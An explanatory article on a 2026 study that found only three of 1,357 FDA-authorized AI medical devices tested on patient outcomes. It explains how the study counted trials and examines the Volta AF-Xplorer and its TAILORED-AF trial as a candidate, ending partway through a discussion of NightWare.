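# The three FDA-authorized AI devices tested on patient outcomes in the August 2026 study

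## How the August 2026 study counted patient-outcome trials

Companies generally need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device in the United States. Since 1995 the agency has authorized more than a thousand devices that use artificial intelligence (AI), most of them for radiology. Authorization does not prove that patients live longer, stay out of hospital or feel better when a clinic uses the device. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for devices that had been tested in trials on such outcomes and found three.

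The text of the article, published in PLOS Digital Health on August 19, 2026, does not name the three devices. The names are also missing from two news reports, *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, and *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026), from the American Society of Clinical Oncology's news site ASCO AI in Oncology. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, a co-author, told AuntMinnie that the device list and trial identifiers accompany the paper, so they should be in its supplementary files. Any product whose trial seems to fit is only a candidate until those data confirm its name. The article's one remark about the three trials as a group is that they had modest sample sizes and limited geographic diversity.

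### AI-enabled devices and the three FDA routes

An AI-enabled device is a medical device with at least one software function that uses AI. The software can be the whole product or part of a machine such as a scanner. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress has excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including programs for hospital administration, general wellness apps, electronic patient records, and decision-support tools that let a clinician check the basis of each recommendation. Hospital AI of those kinds is not among the 1,357 devices, however much it affects patients.

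FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* lists a wide range of products, including software that looks for signs of stroke on scans, whole MRI machines, dental imaging programs, Apple's hypertension notification feature and a semen quality analyzer. Nobody would expect a mortality trial of a semen analyzer, so the share of devices without an outcome trial overstates the share that should have had one but didn't. Nobody has worked out by how much.

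The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk), and the class largely determines the route to market. Most AI-enabled devices are in Class II and take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. On this route, the FDA decides whether the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. According to the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the characteristics differ, the company must submit information showing that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The performance data can come from patients, bench tests or software validation.

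Suppose a company has written software that flags suspected bleeding on head scans, and a product with the same purpose is already on sale. If the company convinces the FDA that its software detects bleeding about as well as the older product, the FDA clears it. The comparison need not cover whether patients recover better when a hospital uses either product. If nobody ever ran an outcome trial on the older product, the new one can be found equivalent without one too. Abulibdeh and colleagues think this is how gaps in evidence pass from one generation of devices to the next.

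The FDA takes a somewhat different position in its 2014 guidance, *The 510(k) Program*. It acknowledges that the 510(k) standard is comparative but says that safety and effectiveness underlie every decision, because it relies in part on its earlier finding that the predicate was safe and effective. The two positions are compatible, because a device can be effective in the sense that it does what its label promises, such as finding a bleed, without anyone having measured what the finding does for the patient. According to the same guidance, the FDA's Office of Device Evaluation requested clinical data for fewer than 10 percent of the 510(k) submissions it reviewed. That figure should not be taken as a rate for AI imaging software, because it is from 2014, when a separate office handled radiological products.

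A low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate can go through the De Novo route. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the company must show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness without relying on an older product, and the probable benefits must outweigh the probable risks, but the FDA asks for clinical data only where applicable. If the FDA grants the request, the device can be a predicate for later 510(k) submissions.

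High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the company to provide clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Few AI products take this path. IntuitionLabs, a software firm, counted 1,553 entries with a 510(k) number, 40 with a De Novo number and 21 with a PMA number in a later version of the FDA list. In strict usage, the FDA "clears" a device through 510(k) and "approves" it through PMA, and "authorized" covers all the routes. Abulibdeh and colleagues define the words this way but call all 1,357 devices "cleared" in their title and much of their text.

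### From 1,357 devices to 34 trials

The authors describe their work as a census of evidence. They did not pool treatment effects or score the trials for risk of bias. The three devices were included because their trials measured patient outcomes, whether or not those outcomes improved.

The researchers compiled their list of devices from the FDA's public list and AI Central, a catalogue from the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute, with a cutoff of December 5, 2025. TrustThink's catalogue entry *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* (2025) gives that day as the release date of an FDA update, which would explain the cutoff. The researchers then removed duplicates by manufacturer, device name and FDA submission number. This step matters because the FDA lists each authorization separately. Philips's EPIQ ultrasound series, for example, has five entries between April and July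 2025 alone. The article's main text doesn't say how many entries were merged, so the total of 1,357 could be closer to a count of authorizations than of distinct products. The FDA also warns that its list is not comprehensive. It finds most entries by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and those summaries leave out most of what a company submits.

The search for evidence had three phases:

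1. An automated search of PubMed, the US database of medical literature, paired variants of each device's name and its manufacturer's name with five outcome terms: mortality, morbidity, length of stay, readmission and complications.
2. A program went through the FDA's 510(k) summary pages and collected links to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial register. Each trial there has an identifier beginning with the letters NCT. The authors checked these links by hand.
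3. For each NCT number, the authors searched PubMed for papers whose database record carries that number, and retrieved the abstracts.

The result depended mostly on the links collected in the second phase. The analysis included only trials that were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov and linked to an authorized device, whether or not they had published anything. The study does not separately report what the first phase's PubMed search found, and it lists the lack of a systematic search for unregistered studies among its limitations. A well-known outcome trial could therefore be missing from the count just because no FDA page referred to it.

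Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5 percent) had a linked trial, 12 had results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and three (0.2 percent) had patient-centered outcomes. The study presents these figures as a funnel and gives each as a share of all 1,357 devices, which hides how uneven the steps are. The first step removes 1,323 devices because the study found no registered trial for them, and it did not examine the endpoints of any other research behind those devices. The study classified the endpoints of the 34 linked trials, and three of them (about 9 percent) had patient-centered outcomes.

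More than 34 AI devices have had some clinical testing. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reported on a separate analysis of 903 devices, of which 505, or 56 percent, had some clinical performance study at the time of clearance. The gap between 56 percent and 2.5 percent is largely because the two studies measured different things. A company can test its software on patients' data without registering a trial, and can register a trial that the FDA's page does not link to.

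The linked trials are spread unevenly across specialties. Radiology has 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. The other 298 devices have 31 trials, or roughly one for every ten devices. Of those 31 trials, 12 are in cardiovascular medicine, six are in neurology, none are in anesthesiology, and 13 are in a mixed group of smaller fields. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. Nine trials enrolled fewer than 100 people, 16 enrolled between 100 and 500, and nine enrolled more than 500. Twenty-three ran only in the United States.

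The study's abstract describes the 34 trials as "registered prospective trials", meaning trials that follow patients forward from enrollment. But its table of trial designs lists 30 prospective studies and four retrospective ones, which look back at existing data. The eligibility rule required prospective registration rather than a prospective design, which probably explains the four. The study also refers to 34 devices and 34 trials interchangeably, as though every device had exactly one trial. That may be true, but a single trial can support two versions of a product, in which case three trials would not correspond to three devices.

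### The endpoint rules

A trial's primary endpoint is the main result it is designed to measure, which the investigators name before they start. The August 2026 study sorted the 34 trials by primary endpoint alone, using definitions set in advance. So a trial whose primary endpoint was accuracy did not count as an outcome trial, even if it also recorded deaths as a secondary result.

| Class of primary endpoint | What belongs in it | Trials |
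|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Diagnostic accuracy, such as sensitivity and specificity; technical performance; physiological readings with no link to a clinical outcome; specimen collection | 28 |
| Process | Workflow efficiency; length of hospital stay with no direct link to a clinical event | 3 |
| Patient-centered | Death; major illness such as a stroke or heart attack; serious adverse events; hospital admission or readmission; quality of life on a validated questionnaire; daily functioning; symptoms that affect daily life | 3 |

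In trials of stroke software, for example, the main result is a surrogate endpoint if it is the percentage of blocked arteries that the software finds, a process measure if it is the number of minutes between the scan and treatment, and a patient-centered endpoint if it is a score of patients' disability some months later. Finding more blockages may not speed up treatment, and faster treatment may not reduce disability, though both effects are reasonable to expect. The software may flag strokes that doctors would have caught anyway, or the delay may be in getting the patient to a hospital that can treat the blockage.

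ASCO AI in Oncology makes the same point for cancer, where a tool may get better at detecting or classifying a finding without improving treatment decisions or extending survival. The site also cautions that the review does not show the other devices to be unsafe or ineffective. Accuracy is worth measuring, and for some products it may be the only sensible thing to measure, but it does not answer the study's question about patient outcomes.

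Reviewers extracted the data by hand on a standard form and settled disagreements by consensus. They did not calculate how often they had agreed before that, reasoning that items such as sample size and endpoint class are mostly factual. This is true of sample size, but endpoint class takes more judgment, because reviewers have to decide whether an adverse event is serious or whether length of stay is linked directly enough to a clinical event. Only three trials were counted as patient-outcome trials, so one different decision would change the headline figure by a third.

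The study counts serious adverse events as patient-centered outcomes. Trials of treatment devices often have a safety endpoint of this kind, which a company can meet by showing that the device causes little harm. Under the rules as written, such a trial would qualify as patient-centered even if it was not designed to find a benefit.

### What the figure of three leaves open

In their abstract and conclusion, Abulibdeh and colleagues describe the three devices as evaluated for outcomes "such as mortality, morbidity, or readmissions", and AuntMinnie repeated the description. Under the study's rules, a trial would also qualify if its primary endpoint was a quality-of-life score, the ability to dress and wash, or the burden of a symptom. The study's table labels the class "mortality, major morbidity, functional status, QoL", with no mention of readmissions. It is possible that none of the three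 trials had death as its main measure, so a search limited to mortality trials could miss all three.

The PubMed search used the headline's narrower scope. Its five terms cover deaths, illness, complications and hospital use, but not quality of life, functioning or symptoms. The search also included length of stay, which the study then classed as a process measure unless it had a direct link to a clinical event. In its recommendations for future trials, the study lists length of stay as a patient-centered outcome. These inconsistencies did not necessarily change the count, because the linked trials came from FDA pages and not from the PubMed search. But "patient outcomes" covers slightly different things in different parts of the article.

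The number three also recurs in the results, but the groups of three may not be the same. Three of the linked trials are in radiology, three tested devices that guide treatment, three had process endpoints, and three reported results by race or ethnicity. The study does not connect the three treatment-guidance devices with the three that had patient-centered outcomes, though treatment trials more often measure how patients fare.

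It is also unclear whether all three trials have published results. The study's table covers the endpoints of all 34 registered trials, including those that have reported nothing, so a trial could be counted for its patient-outcome endpoint without having posted a result. According to the study's text, however, twelve devices reached peer-reviewed publication, "with only 3 (0.2%) reporting patient outcomes". The plain reading is that these three devices are among the twelve.

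Both statements can be true of the same three devices only if all three patient-centered trials were published, although just nine of the other 31 were. If publication were unrelated to the choice of endpoint, the probability of that would be (12 × 11 × 10) / (34 × 33 × 32), or a little under 4 percent. The two are probably related, since a company that has paid for an outcome trial has good reason to publish a favorable result, so the low probability doesn't prove there was an error. "Reporting patient outcomes" may instead refer to papers that mention such outcomes anywhere, including as secondary results, in which case the three in the text could differ from the three in the table.

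The August 2026 study most likely refers to the same three devices throughout and uses "reporting" loosely to mean what a trial set out to measure. Its remark about modest samples and limited geography does not settle whether results exist, because a trial's registry record lists enrollment and location before any results. Of the 34 devices with a linked trial, 22 had no results posted on the register, and the study's search found no publication for 22. The study does not give the overlap between these two groups, so between 12 and 24 devices had public results of either kind.

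## Which three devices the study counted

Two more news reports on the study, both from September 8, 2026, do not name the three devices either. In *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices*, Borfitz (2026) interviewed Leo Anthony Celi, a co-author of the study, and Rodrigo Gameiro, a physician active in Celi's research consortium, MIT Critical Data. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) summarizes the study's figures. The article's supplement is therefore the most likely place to find the names.

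### What the supplement contains

Abulibdeh and colleagues published two supplementary files. S1 Data is a spreadsheet of the linked trials. They describe it as listing each trial's NCT number, specialty, clinical task, design, sample size, locations, age range, eligibility exclusions, type of developer, and the point in the clinical workflow where the software is used. Their description doesn't mention device names or primary endpoints, so the spreadsheet should show which 34 trials they started from but may not show which three had patient-centered endpoints.

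S1 File is a PDF in twelve parts. Part S-05 covers the rules for classifying outcomes, S-07 has supplementary results, S-08 describes the individual trials, and S-12 covers the search strategy and code availability. The device names are most likely in S-08, because a table of trials would be hard to use if it didn't identify the device tested in each one. S-05 could help with endpoints that are hard to classify.

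The methods section matches what Cajas Ordóñez told AuntMinnie about a full device list, but neither file's description mentions one. The descriptions may be incomplete. Gameiro told Borfitz that the group is tracing each device's chain of predicates to see where it ends, so a later paper may name devices that the August article left out.

### Recovering the names from the trial numbers

Even if the files contain only NCT numbers, a reader can probably work out the names in four steps:

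1. Copy the 34 NCT numbers from S1 Data.
2. Look up each trial on ClinicalTrials.gov and read its primary outcome. By the study's count, 31 trials should drop out because their endpoints were surrogates or process measures.
3. Note the sponsor and product in each of the remaining entries, and find them on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. Every device on that list has a link to its record in an FDA database.
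4. Check that the FDA record contains the same NCT number.

The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database has a "Clinical Trials" field for a trial's registration number. The record for Onera SleepMap, software that detects events in overnight sleep recordings, lists NCT05310708 there. SleepMap cannot be one of the three devices, because the FDA cleared it on March 8, 2026, three months after the study's cutoff.

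The second step takes judgment, and a careful reader might count two trials or five. That reader would then have to compare the doubtful endpoints with the rules in S-05. Sponsors can also edit their registry entries, so the current wording may differ from what the researchers saw. It is unclear when they saw it. Their reference list dates their visits to ClinicalTrials.gov and the FDA list to July 29, 2025, but the study covers devices authorized through December 5, so they may have gone back later without updating the references.

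A reader can also start with a product and ask its vendor about the trial. Cajas Ordóñez advises medical practices to ask for the trial's registration number and primary endpoint before they buy. Any company behind one of the three devices should be able to answer, and would have a commercial reason to.

### What the article reveals about the three

All three devices probably reached the market through the 510(k) route, because the researchers collected their NCT numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, and the FDA keeps De Novo requests and premarket approvals in separate databases. This is good evidence but not proof, since the researchers could have used "510(k) summary pages" loosely for FDA records of every kind. Borfitz gives the figure of three and then writes that "they" were cleared through 510(k), but "they" could refer to all 1,357 devices.

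If the three patient-outcome trials had been drawn at random from the 34 linked trials, there would be about a 74 percent chance that at least one was cardiovascular and a 25 percent chance that at least one was in radiology. They were not drawn at random, and the chance for radiology is somewhat lower than 25 percent. Radiology software usually gives its result to a doctor, and what happens to the patient then depends on many later decisions, so a company has less reason to choose a patient outcome as the main measure.

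None of the 34 trials is in anesthesiology, which rules that specialty out. The specialty names appear to follow the FDA's review panels, which do not always match the field in which doctors use a device, so looking up a candidate's panel is safer than guessing. On the FDA's list, Salix Coronary Plaque is under radiology and HeartFlow Analysis is under cardiovascular, although both deal with the arteries of the heart. Mazor X, a robotic system for spine surgery, is under neurology. Tyto Care's software for detecting rhonchi, a type of abnormal breathing sound, is under anesthesiology and so is presumably excluded.

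At least one of the three trials had an industry sponsor, and most likely all three did, because only two of the 34 had any other kind of sponsorship (one was academic and one was a partnership between a company and an academic institution). It is less clear whether any of the three was randomized. According to the study's abstract, 62 percent of the 34 studies were observational, meaning that researchers followed patients without assigning them to a treatment or test. That is 21 studies, and the three could be among them or among the 13 with some other design.

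The study's remark about "modest sample sizes and limited geographic diversity" rules out few trials. The study proposes that future outcome trials enroll at least 2,000 patients, so a trial of 1,000 might well count as modest. "Limited geographic diversity" could describe a trial in one American city or in several wealthy countries. A trial with tens of thousands of patients on several continents would be a poor fit.

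The three treatment-guidance devices may not be the three that were tested on patient outcomes. A trial of diagnostic software could use hospital admissions as its main measure, and treatment software could be tested only on how accurately it picks a target.

### A checklist for candidate devices

A device has to meet three conditions to be counted. The table shows how they apply to the Volta AF-Xplorer, software that helps doctors treat an abnormal heart rhythm.

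| Condition | Where to check | Volta AF-Xplorer |
|---|---|---|
| On the list of AI devices by December 5, 2025 | The FDA's list or the American College of Radiology's AI Central | Yes, cleared May 9, 2025 |
| An NCT number in its FDA record | The "Clinical Trials" field or the 510(k) summary | Yes, NCT04702451 |
| A patient-centered primary endpoint | The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.gov | Doubtful: freedom from atrial fibrillation |

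Most devices with a linked trial don't qualify because the trial's endpoint wasn't a patient outcome. One that would be excluded for this reason is NightOwl, a home sleep apnea test from the Belgian company Ectosense. 510k Database, an independent site that combines FDA records with registry data, links it to a completed trial of 106 patients at three sites. The trial's primary outcome was a correlation between measurements of the apnea–hypopnea index, the number of times an hour that a sleeper's breathing stops or becomes shallow. That outcome shows whether the test measures apnea correctly, not whether patients benefit from taking it, so NightOwl could not be one of the three even if it is on the AI list. The registry still classes the trial as "interventional", so that label doesn't show that a trial measured patient outcomes.

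The study was meant to cover every authorized AI device, so any product that meets all three conditions should be among the three. If a fourth device clearly meets them, the researchers must have missed its trial or classified its endpoint differently. They acknowledge that they could not get the full text of every 510(k) summary page, so they could have missed a trial.

### The Volta AF-Xplorer

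Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm in the upper chambers of the heart. When drugs do not control it, doctors can perform an ablation, in which they pass a catheter into the heart and destroy small areas of tissue that start or sustain the abnormal rhythm. They usually target the tissue around the pulmonary veins. The AF-Xplorer, made by Volta Medical of Marseille, analyzes electrical signals from the catheter during the procedure and marks other areas where the signals have a pattern called spatiotemporal dispersion. The doctor can then ablate those areas as well.

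The device meets the listing condition. It is on the FDA's list under submission number K243812, with a decision date of May 9, 2025, which is before both the December cutoff and the July date in the study's references. A newer version, the AF-Xplorer II, has its own entry from September 12, 2025.

It also meets the condition on the NCT number. Volta's 510(k) summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, cites NCT04702451, a randomized trial called Tailored-AF. *K243812* in the 510k Database links the clearance to the same trial. Volta had already marketed technologically identical software with a statement that its clinical significance for guiding ablation "has not been established by clinical investigations". Unusually, the company submitted the trial as evidence for removing that statement, and the FDA cleared the device without the statement.

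The doctors in the trial used an earlier Volta product, VX1, rather than the AF-Xplorer. The AF-Xplorer still qualifies, because the study required only a link between a trial and an authorized device. But if the FDA's records for VX1 or the AF-Xplorer II contain the same NCT number, the trial would be linked to several entries on the device list.

The endpoint condition is much harder to settle. The registered primary outcome is the number of participants free from documented atrial fibrillation after one ablation. According to FDA documents, a patient counted as a success if no episode longer than 30 seconds was recorded between three and twelve months after the procedure. By that measure, ablation succeeded in 88 percent of patients in the AI-guided group and 70 percent in the comparison group.

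This could reasonably be called a patient outcome. Everyone in the trial had persistent atrial fibrillation that drugs had failed to control, and they had the procedure to get rid of it. If the fibrillation comes back, the treatment has failed in a way that a patient would probably care about. A reviewer could class its return as major morbidity, alongside strokes and heart attacks.

The case against counting this endpoint as a patient outcome is stronger under the study's written rules. A patient may not notice 30 seconds of fibrillation. Participants sent in recordings from a portable monitor every week and whenever they had symptoms, so the trial could detect episodes that patients didn't feel. That makes the endpoint look more like a physiological reading, which would count as a surrogate under those rules.

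The endpoint also leaves out other rhythm problems. Atrial tachycardia, a different abnormal rhythm, occurred more often in the AI-guided group, and a patient who had it could still count as a success. When the investigators counted all atrial arrhythmias after one or two procedures, 76 percent of the AI-guided group and 71 percent of the comparison group were free of them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Freedom from fibrillation is therefore an imperfect measure of whether a patient's heart rhythm is normal, and a weaker measure of how the patient feels.

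A primary safety measure could change the classification, but 510k Database lists only the fibrillation measure as a primary outcome. If the reviewers applied their rules strictly, they would have put Tailored-AF among the 28 trials with surrogate endpoints. However, the reviewers had backgrounds in clinical research and engineering, and a clinical researcher could easily have argued for the other category.

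The rest of the trial's profile fits the article's description fairly well. The investigators randomized 370 patients (the registry gives an enrollment of 377), which is modest by the article's standards. They worked at 26 centers in the United States and four European countries, a wider spread than in most of the linked trials, though it could still count as limited by the article's standards.

It is also unclear which clinical task the study would have listed for the device. The registry gives the trial's purpose as treatment, which suggests treatment guidance. But the FDA classifies the AF-Xplorer as a "programmable diagnostic computer", and its official use is to help doctors annotate maps of the heart. A reviewer using that description could have put it with the 20 diagnostic devices.

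If NCT04702451 is missing from the S1 Data spreadsheet, the AF-Xplorer is not one of the three devices. If the number is there, whether the device counts depends on how the study classified freedom from atrial fibrillation.

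## Randomized trials with patient outcomes as the main measure

The number of randomized trials is unknown without the names of the three devices. The strongest candidate with a randomized trial is the AF-Xplorer, which was tested in TAILORED-AF. NightWare, a smartwatch system for people with trauma-related nightmares, was also tested in a randomized trial that measured sleep, symptoms and quality of life. Those outcomes fit the August 2026 study's definition more easily than the heart rhythm outcome in TAILORED-AF. But it is unclear whether NightWare is on the AI list or whether its FDA record cites the trial, so it does not qualify as a candidate.

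In a randomized trial, investigators assign the new treatment to patients at random. If doctors had chosen who would get AI-guided ablation, they might have picked the patients whose fibrillation had lasted longest, who tend to do worse whatever the treatment. Or the hospitals that bought the software might have had the most experienced doctors, whose patients would have done better anyway. Random assignment leaves such differences to luck, including those nobody thought to measure, and investigators can calculate how large a gap between the groups luck alone is likely to produce.

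Most trials of medical AI are not randomized. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to sort the entries on ClinicalTrials.gov and found 8,532 AI trials. About 2,600 of them (30.5 percent) were randomized, far more than the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues linked to authorized devices. Rokach counted any trial involving AI, including trials of software that no company has taken to the FDA. Academic or non-profit institutions sponsored 83 percent of the trials Rokach counted, while companies sponsored almost all of the 34.

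### What TAILORED-AF compared

The standard ablation for atrial fibrillation is pulmonary vein isolation. The doctor destroys a ring of tissue around the veins that bring blood back from the lungs, so that stray electrical signals from the veins cannot spread into the heart. This works well when the fibrillation comes and goes. Only about half of patients with persistent fibrillation have long-term success, according to the trial's main report, *Artificial intelligence for individualized treatment of persistent atrial fibrillation* (Deisenhofer, Albenque and colleagues, 2025). Most earlier randomized trials of adding lines of ablation in standard places found no improvement.

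Volta's software looks for places where the fibrillation may be sustaining itself. The investigators define spatiotemporal dispersion as a cluster of three or more neighboring electrical recordings whose activity, taken in sequence, spans a full fibrillation cycle. This pattern suggests a signal is circling within a small area.

The software combines a neural network with a model that applies decision trees to features its designers chose. Volta trained both models in 2017 on 275,020 labeled recordings. During a procedure, the software analyzes each signal in less than a tenth of a second and alerts the doctor with visual cues and sounds.

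The software had an area under the curve of 0.94 against human labels on 113,920 test recordings, which means that it would rank a random recording with dispersion above a random recording without it 94 percent of the time. Five heart-rhythm specialists also labeled a separate set of recordings. The software's median estimated probability of dispersion was 0.02 when none of the five saw it and 0.83 when all of them did.

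In the AI-guided group, the doctors mapped both upper chambers of the heart, marked and ablated the areas the software highlighted, and then isolated the pulmonary veins. If the fibrillation changed into an atrial tachycardia, the protocol required them to find and ablate its source too. They aimed to restore a normal rhythm before the procedure ended.

Patients in the comparison group had pulmonary vein isolation only, except that their doctors also treated a common type of flutter in the right atrium if they saw it. The protocol barred any other lines of ablation during the first procedure.

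The two groups therefore differed in much more than the use of AI. Doctors ablated 31 percent of the left atrium in the AI-guided group and 17 percent in the comparison group, and they targeted tachycardias in only one group. The trial can show that the combined treatment works better than vein isolation. It would have needed a third group, in which doctors ablated just as extensively but chose the targets themselves, to show that the software matters.

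Deisenhofer and colleagues write that AI "seems to have been pivotal". They reason that earlier attempts to target electrical patterns did not succeed in large trials, probably because doctors disagreed about which signals qualified, while the software gave 51 doctors at 26 centers the same standard. This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it.

The investigators enrolled adults who had symptoms, whose fibrillation had lasted between three months and five years and had not responded to at least one drug, and who had never had an ablation. They excluded people with severe obesity, a very enlarged left atrium, earlier surgery on certain heart valves, or chronic severe heart failure. American centers also excluded anyone whose fibrillation had lasted more than a year, because no ablation catheter had US approval for such patients. The average age was 66, and 21 percent of the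 patients were women.

The software was already on the market when the trial began. Volta's FDA clearance is dated September 16, 2020, according to Innolitics (2020), a company that republishes FDA documents, and the trial enrolled its first patients in February 2021. Volta froze the software's model in 2020 so that all patients would get the same one. Using the software to guide ablation was still investigational in the United States, so the trial needed a special exemption from the FDA.

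### The results of TAILORED-AF

The table gives the main results. A hazard ratio compares how quickly recurrences happened in the two groups, and a value below 1 favors AI guidance. If the 95 percent interval includes 1, chance could explain the difference.

| Result at 12 months | AI-guided | Vein isolation only | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free of fibrillation after one procedure | 88% | 70% | 0.34 (0.21 to 0.57) |
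| Free of all atrial arrhythmias after one procedure | 60% | 60% | 0.94 (0.68 to 1.31) |
| Free of all atrial arrhythmias after one or two procedures | 76% | 71% | 0.77 (0.51 to 1.16) |

The first row is the primary endpoint. In the AI-guided group, 158 of 180 patients stayed free of fibrillation, compared with 124 of 177 in the comparison group. From those counts, the difference is about 18 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 9 to 26. For every six patients who had the longer, AI-guided procedure, about one more avoided a recurrence within the year.

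This result holds up after accounting for withdrawals and heart-rhythm drugs. The analysis left out 13 patients who had an ablation but withdrew during the first three months, seven from the AI-guided group and six from the comparison group. Even if all seven had relapsed and all six had stayed free of fibrillation, 84 percent of the AI-guided group and 71 percent of the comparison group would have been free of it, a difference still unlikely to be due to chance. Patients could count as free of fibrillation while taking drugs that control heart rhythm, and more patients in the AI-guided group were taking them at the end (32 against 19). Among the 306 patients not taking such drugs, 86 percent of the AI-guided group and 68 percent of the comparison group were free of fibrillation.

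The second row is much less favorable to the software because, after one procedure, the same share of each group was free of every atrial arrhythmia. Subtracting the second row from the first shows that about 28 percent of the AI-guided group had no fibrillation but had another arrhythmia, compared with about 10 percent of the other group. In effect, many patients in the AI-guided group had a tachycardia instead of fibrillation.

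Deisenhofer and colleagues regard that exchange as progress. A tachycardia is a simpler, more regular rhythm than fibrillation, doctors understand its mechanism better, and they can usually ablate it. In the AI-guided group, 43 of the 50 patients who had a repeat procedure had it for a tachycardia, and doctors stopped the tachycardia in all 43. In the comparison group, 29 of the 38 repeat procedures were for fibrillation.

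But a second ablation is a burden on the patient. In the AI-guided group, 28 percent had one, against 21 percent in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors knew which treatment each patient had received, which may have affected how readily they offered another procedure, particularly if they expected a tachycardia to be easy to treat.

It is also unclear whether the AI-guided group ended up better off after the extra procedures. Deisenhofer and colleagues write in their discussion that these patients were more often free of any arrhythmia after an average of 1.26 procedures. In the main analysis, the advantage was five percentage points, and its confidence interval includes zero. They report a significant advantage only among the 269 patients whose treatment and monitoring had followed the protocol closely. Leaving out the other patients weakens randomization's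 protection against bias, because the reasons for missing a recording or departing from the protocol may differ between groups.

The software may help some patients more than others. In a planned separate analysis of 196 patients whose fibrillation had lasted at least six months, 88 percent of those who had AI-guided ablation were free of fibrillation, compared with 65 percent of those who had vein isolation alone. The investigators suggest that long-standing fibrillation changes the heart muscle, so more of the tissue that sustains it lies outside the veins. That makes biological sense, but they did not adjust their secondary analyses for the number of comparisons.

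### Harms, blinding and funding

The AI-guided procedure took almost twice as long, averaging 178 minutes compared with 92. It also required more time applying heat to the heart (42 minutes compared with 20) and more X-ray time (nine minutes compared with five).

Five patients in each group had a major complication of the procedure, including two with bleeding around the heart or a perforation. Minor complications affected 15 patients in the AI-guided group and six in the comparison group. Most of the difference came from fluid overload, which doctors treated with diuretics, and from inflammation or fluid around the heart. Nobody had a stroke. Two patients in the AI-guided group died, one of a nerve disease and one of cancer, and the investigators judged both deaths unrelated to the ablation.

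The overall safety measure combined death, stroke or transient ischemic attack (a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain), and serious adverse events related to treatment. These events occurred in eight of 187 AI-guided patients and five of 183 others. The trial was too small to support Deisenhofer and colleagues' conclusion that safety did not differ. They had planned to test whether the event rate with AI guidance was at most 2.5 percentage points higher than with vein isolation. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95 percent interval from about two percentage points lower to about five points higher, so the increase could exceed that margin.

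The trial report describes the design as double-blind, while the FDA record reproduced in Innolitics' *Volta AF-Xplorer* describes it as single-blind. The difference is probably in terminology. Neither the patients nor the specialists who read the heart recordings knew which procedure each patient had received, but the doctors who performed the ablations had to know. Blinding these specialists matters most for the primary endpoint because they decided whether each patient had relapsed.

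Volta Medical paid for the trial and designed it with advice from a steering committee. An independent research organization did the primary analysis, three outside specialists monitored safety, and the first author had the final say over the text, all of which limited the company's influence. However, at least one author is affiliated with Volta, and the company's privacy obligations prevent outside researchers from getting the source data to check the analysis.

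No comparable independent trial seems to have repeated the result. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology*, from August 2026, still describes TAILORED-AF as the most direct clinical evidence for AI-guided ablation. *Ablation for Atrial Fibrillation*, a review from December 2025, names one other AI system with published data on dispersion, Ockham, which is available only for research. Repeating TAILORED-AF without Volta's funding, preferably with a comparison group given extra ablation without the software, would greatly clarify how much the AI contributes.

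### Whether freedom from fibrillation is a patient outcome

The trial report contains evidence both for and against counting TAILORED-AF among the three. Investigators graded how much heart trouble limited patients' physical activity. About three-quarters of the patients with a recorded grade had some limitation, which supports treating their fibrillation as an illness that affects daily life.

However, none of the report's efficacy endpoints is a symptom score, a quality-of-life questionnaire or a measure of what patients could do. The report therefore has no direct evidence that patients with fewer recorded episodes felt better, but Abulibdeh and colleagues require a patient-centered endpoint to reflect a benefit "directly".

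TAILORED-AF could also have been counted because of an inconsistency in its trial report. The combined measure of death, stroke and serious adverse events is a secondary endpoint in the text but the "primary safety endpoint" in a footnote to the table of adverse events. The August 2026 study treats these events as patient-centered, so a reviewer who relied on the footnote could have counted the trial without deciding how to classify fibrillation. This is less likely than a surrogate classification, because the reviewers worked mainly from registry entries, using publications to fill gaps, and the registry lists only fibrillation as the primary outcome.

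### The NightWare trial in veterans

NightWare avoids most of this difficulty because its trial measured how people slept and felt. The software runs on an Apple Watch and tracks the wearer's heart rate and movement at night. According to *Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review of FDA-authorized products for psychiatric care, it turns these readings into a "Stress Index". When the index crosses a threshold, the watch vibrates, which is meant to interrupt the nightmare without waking the person. The FDA authorized NightWare in 2020 for nightmare disorder associated with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

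The FDA authorized NightWare through a De Novo grant, DEN200033. This is one reason to doubt that NightWare is among the three, because Abulibdeh and colleagues collected their trial numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages. That assessment would change if the S1 Data spreadsheet listed the trial in veterans (NCT04040387) or a later trial that participants joined remotely (NCT03934658).

In 2019 Psychiatric News reported early results from 20 veterans who had used the device for a month, with no comparison group. Eighteen improved noticeably, with an average gain of 4.5 points on the Pittsburgh Sleep Quality Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 21.

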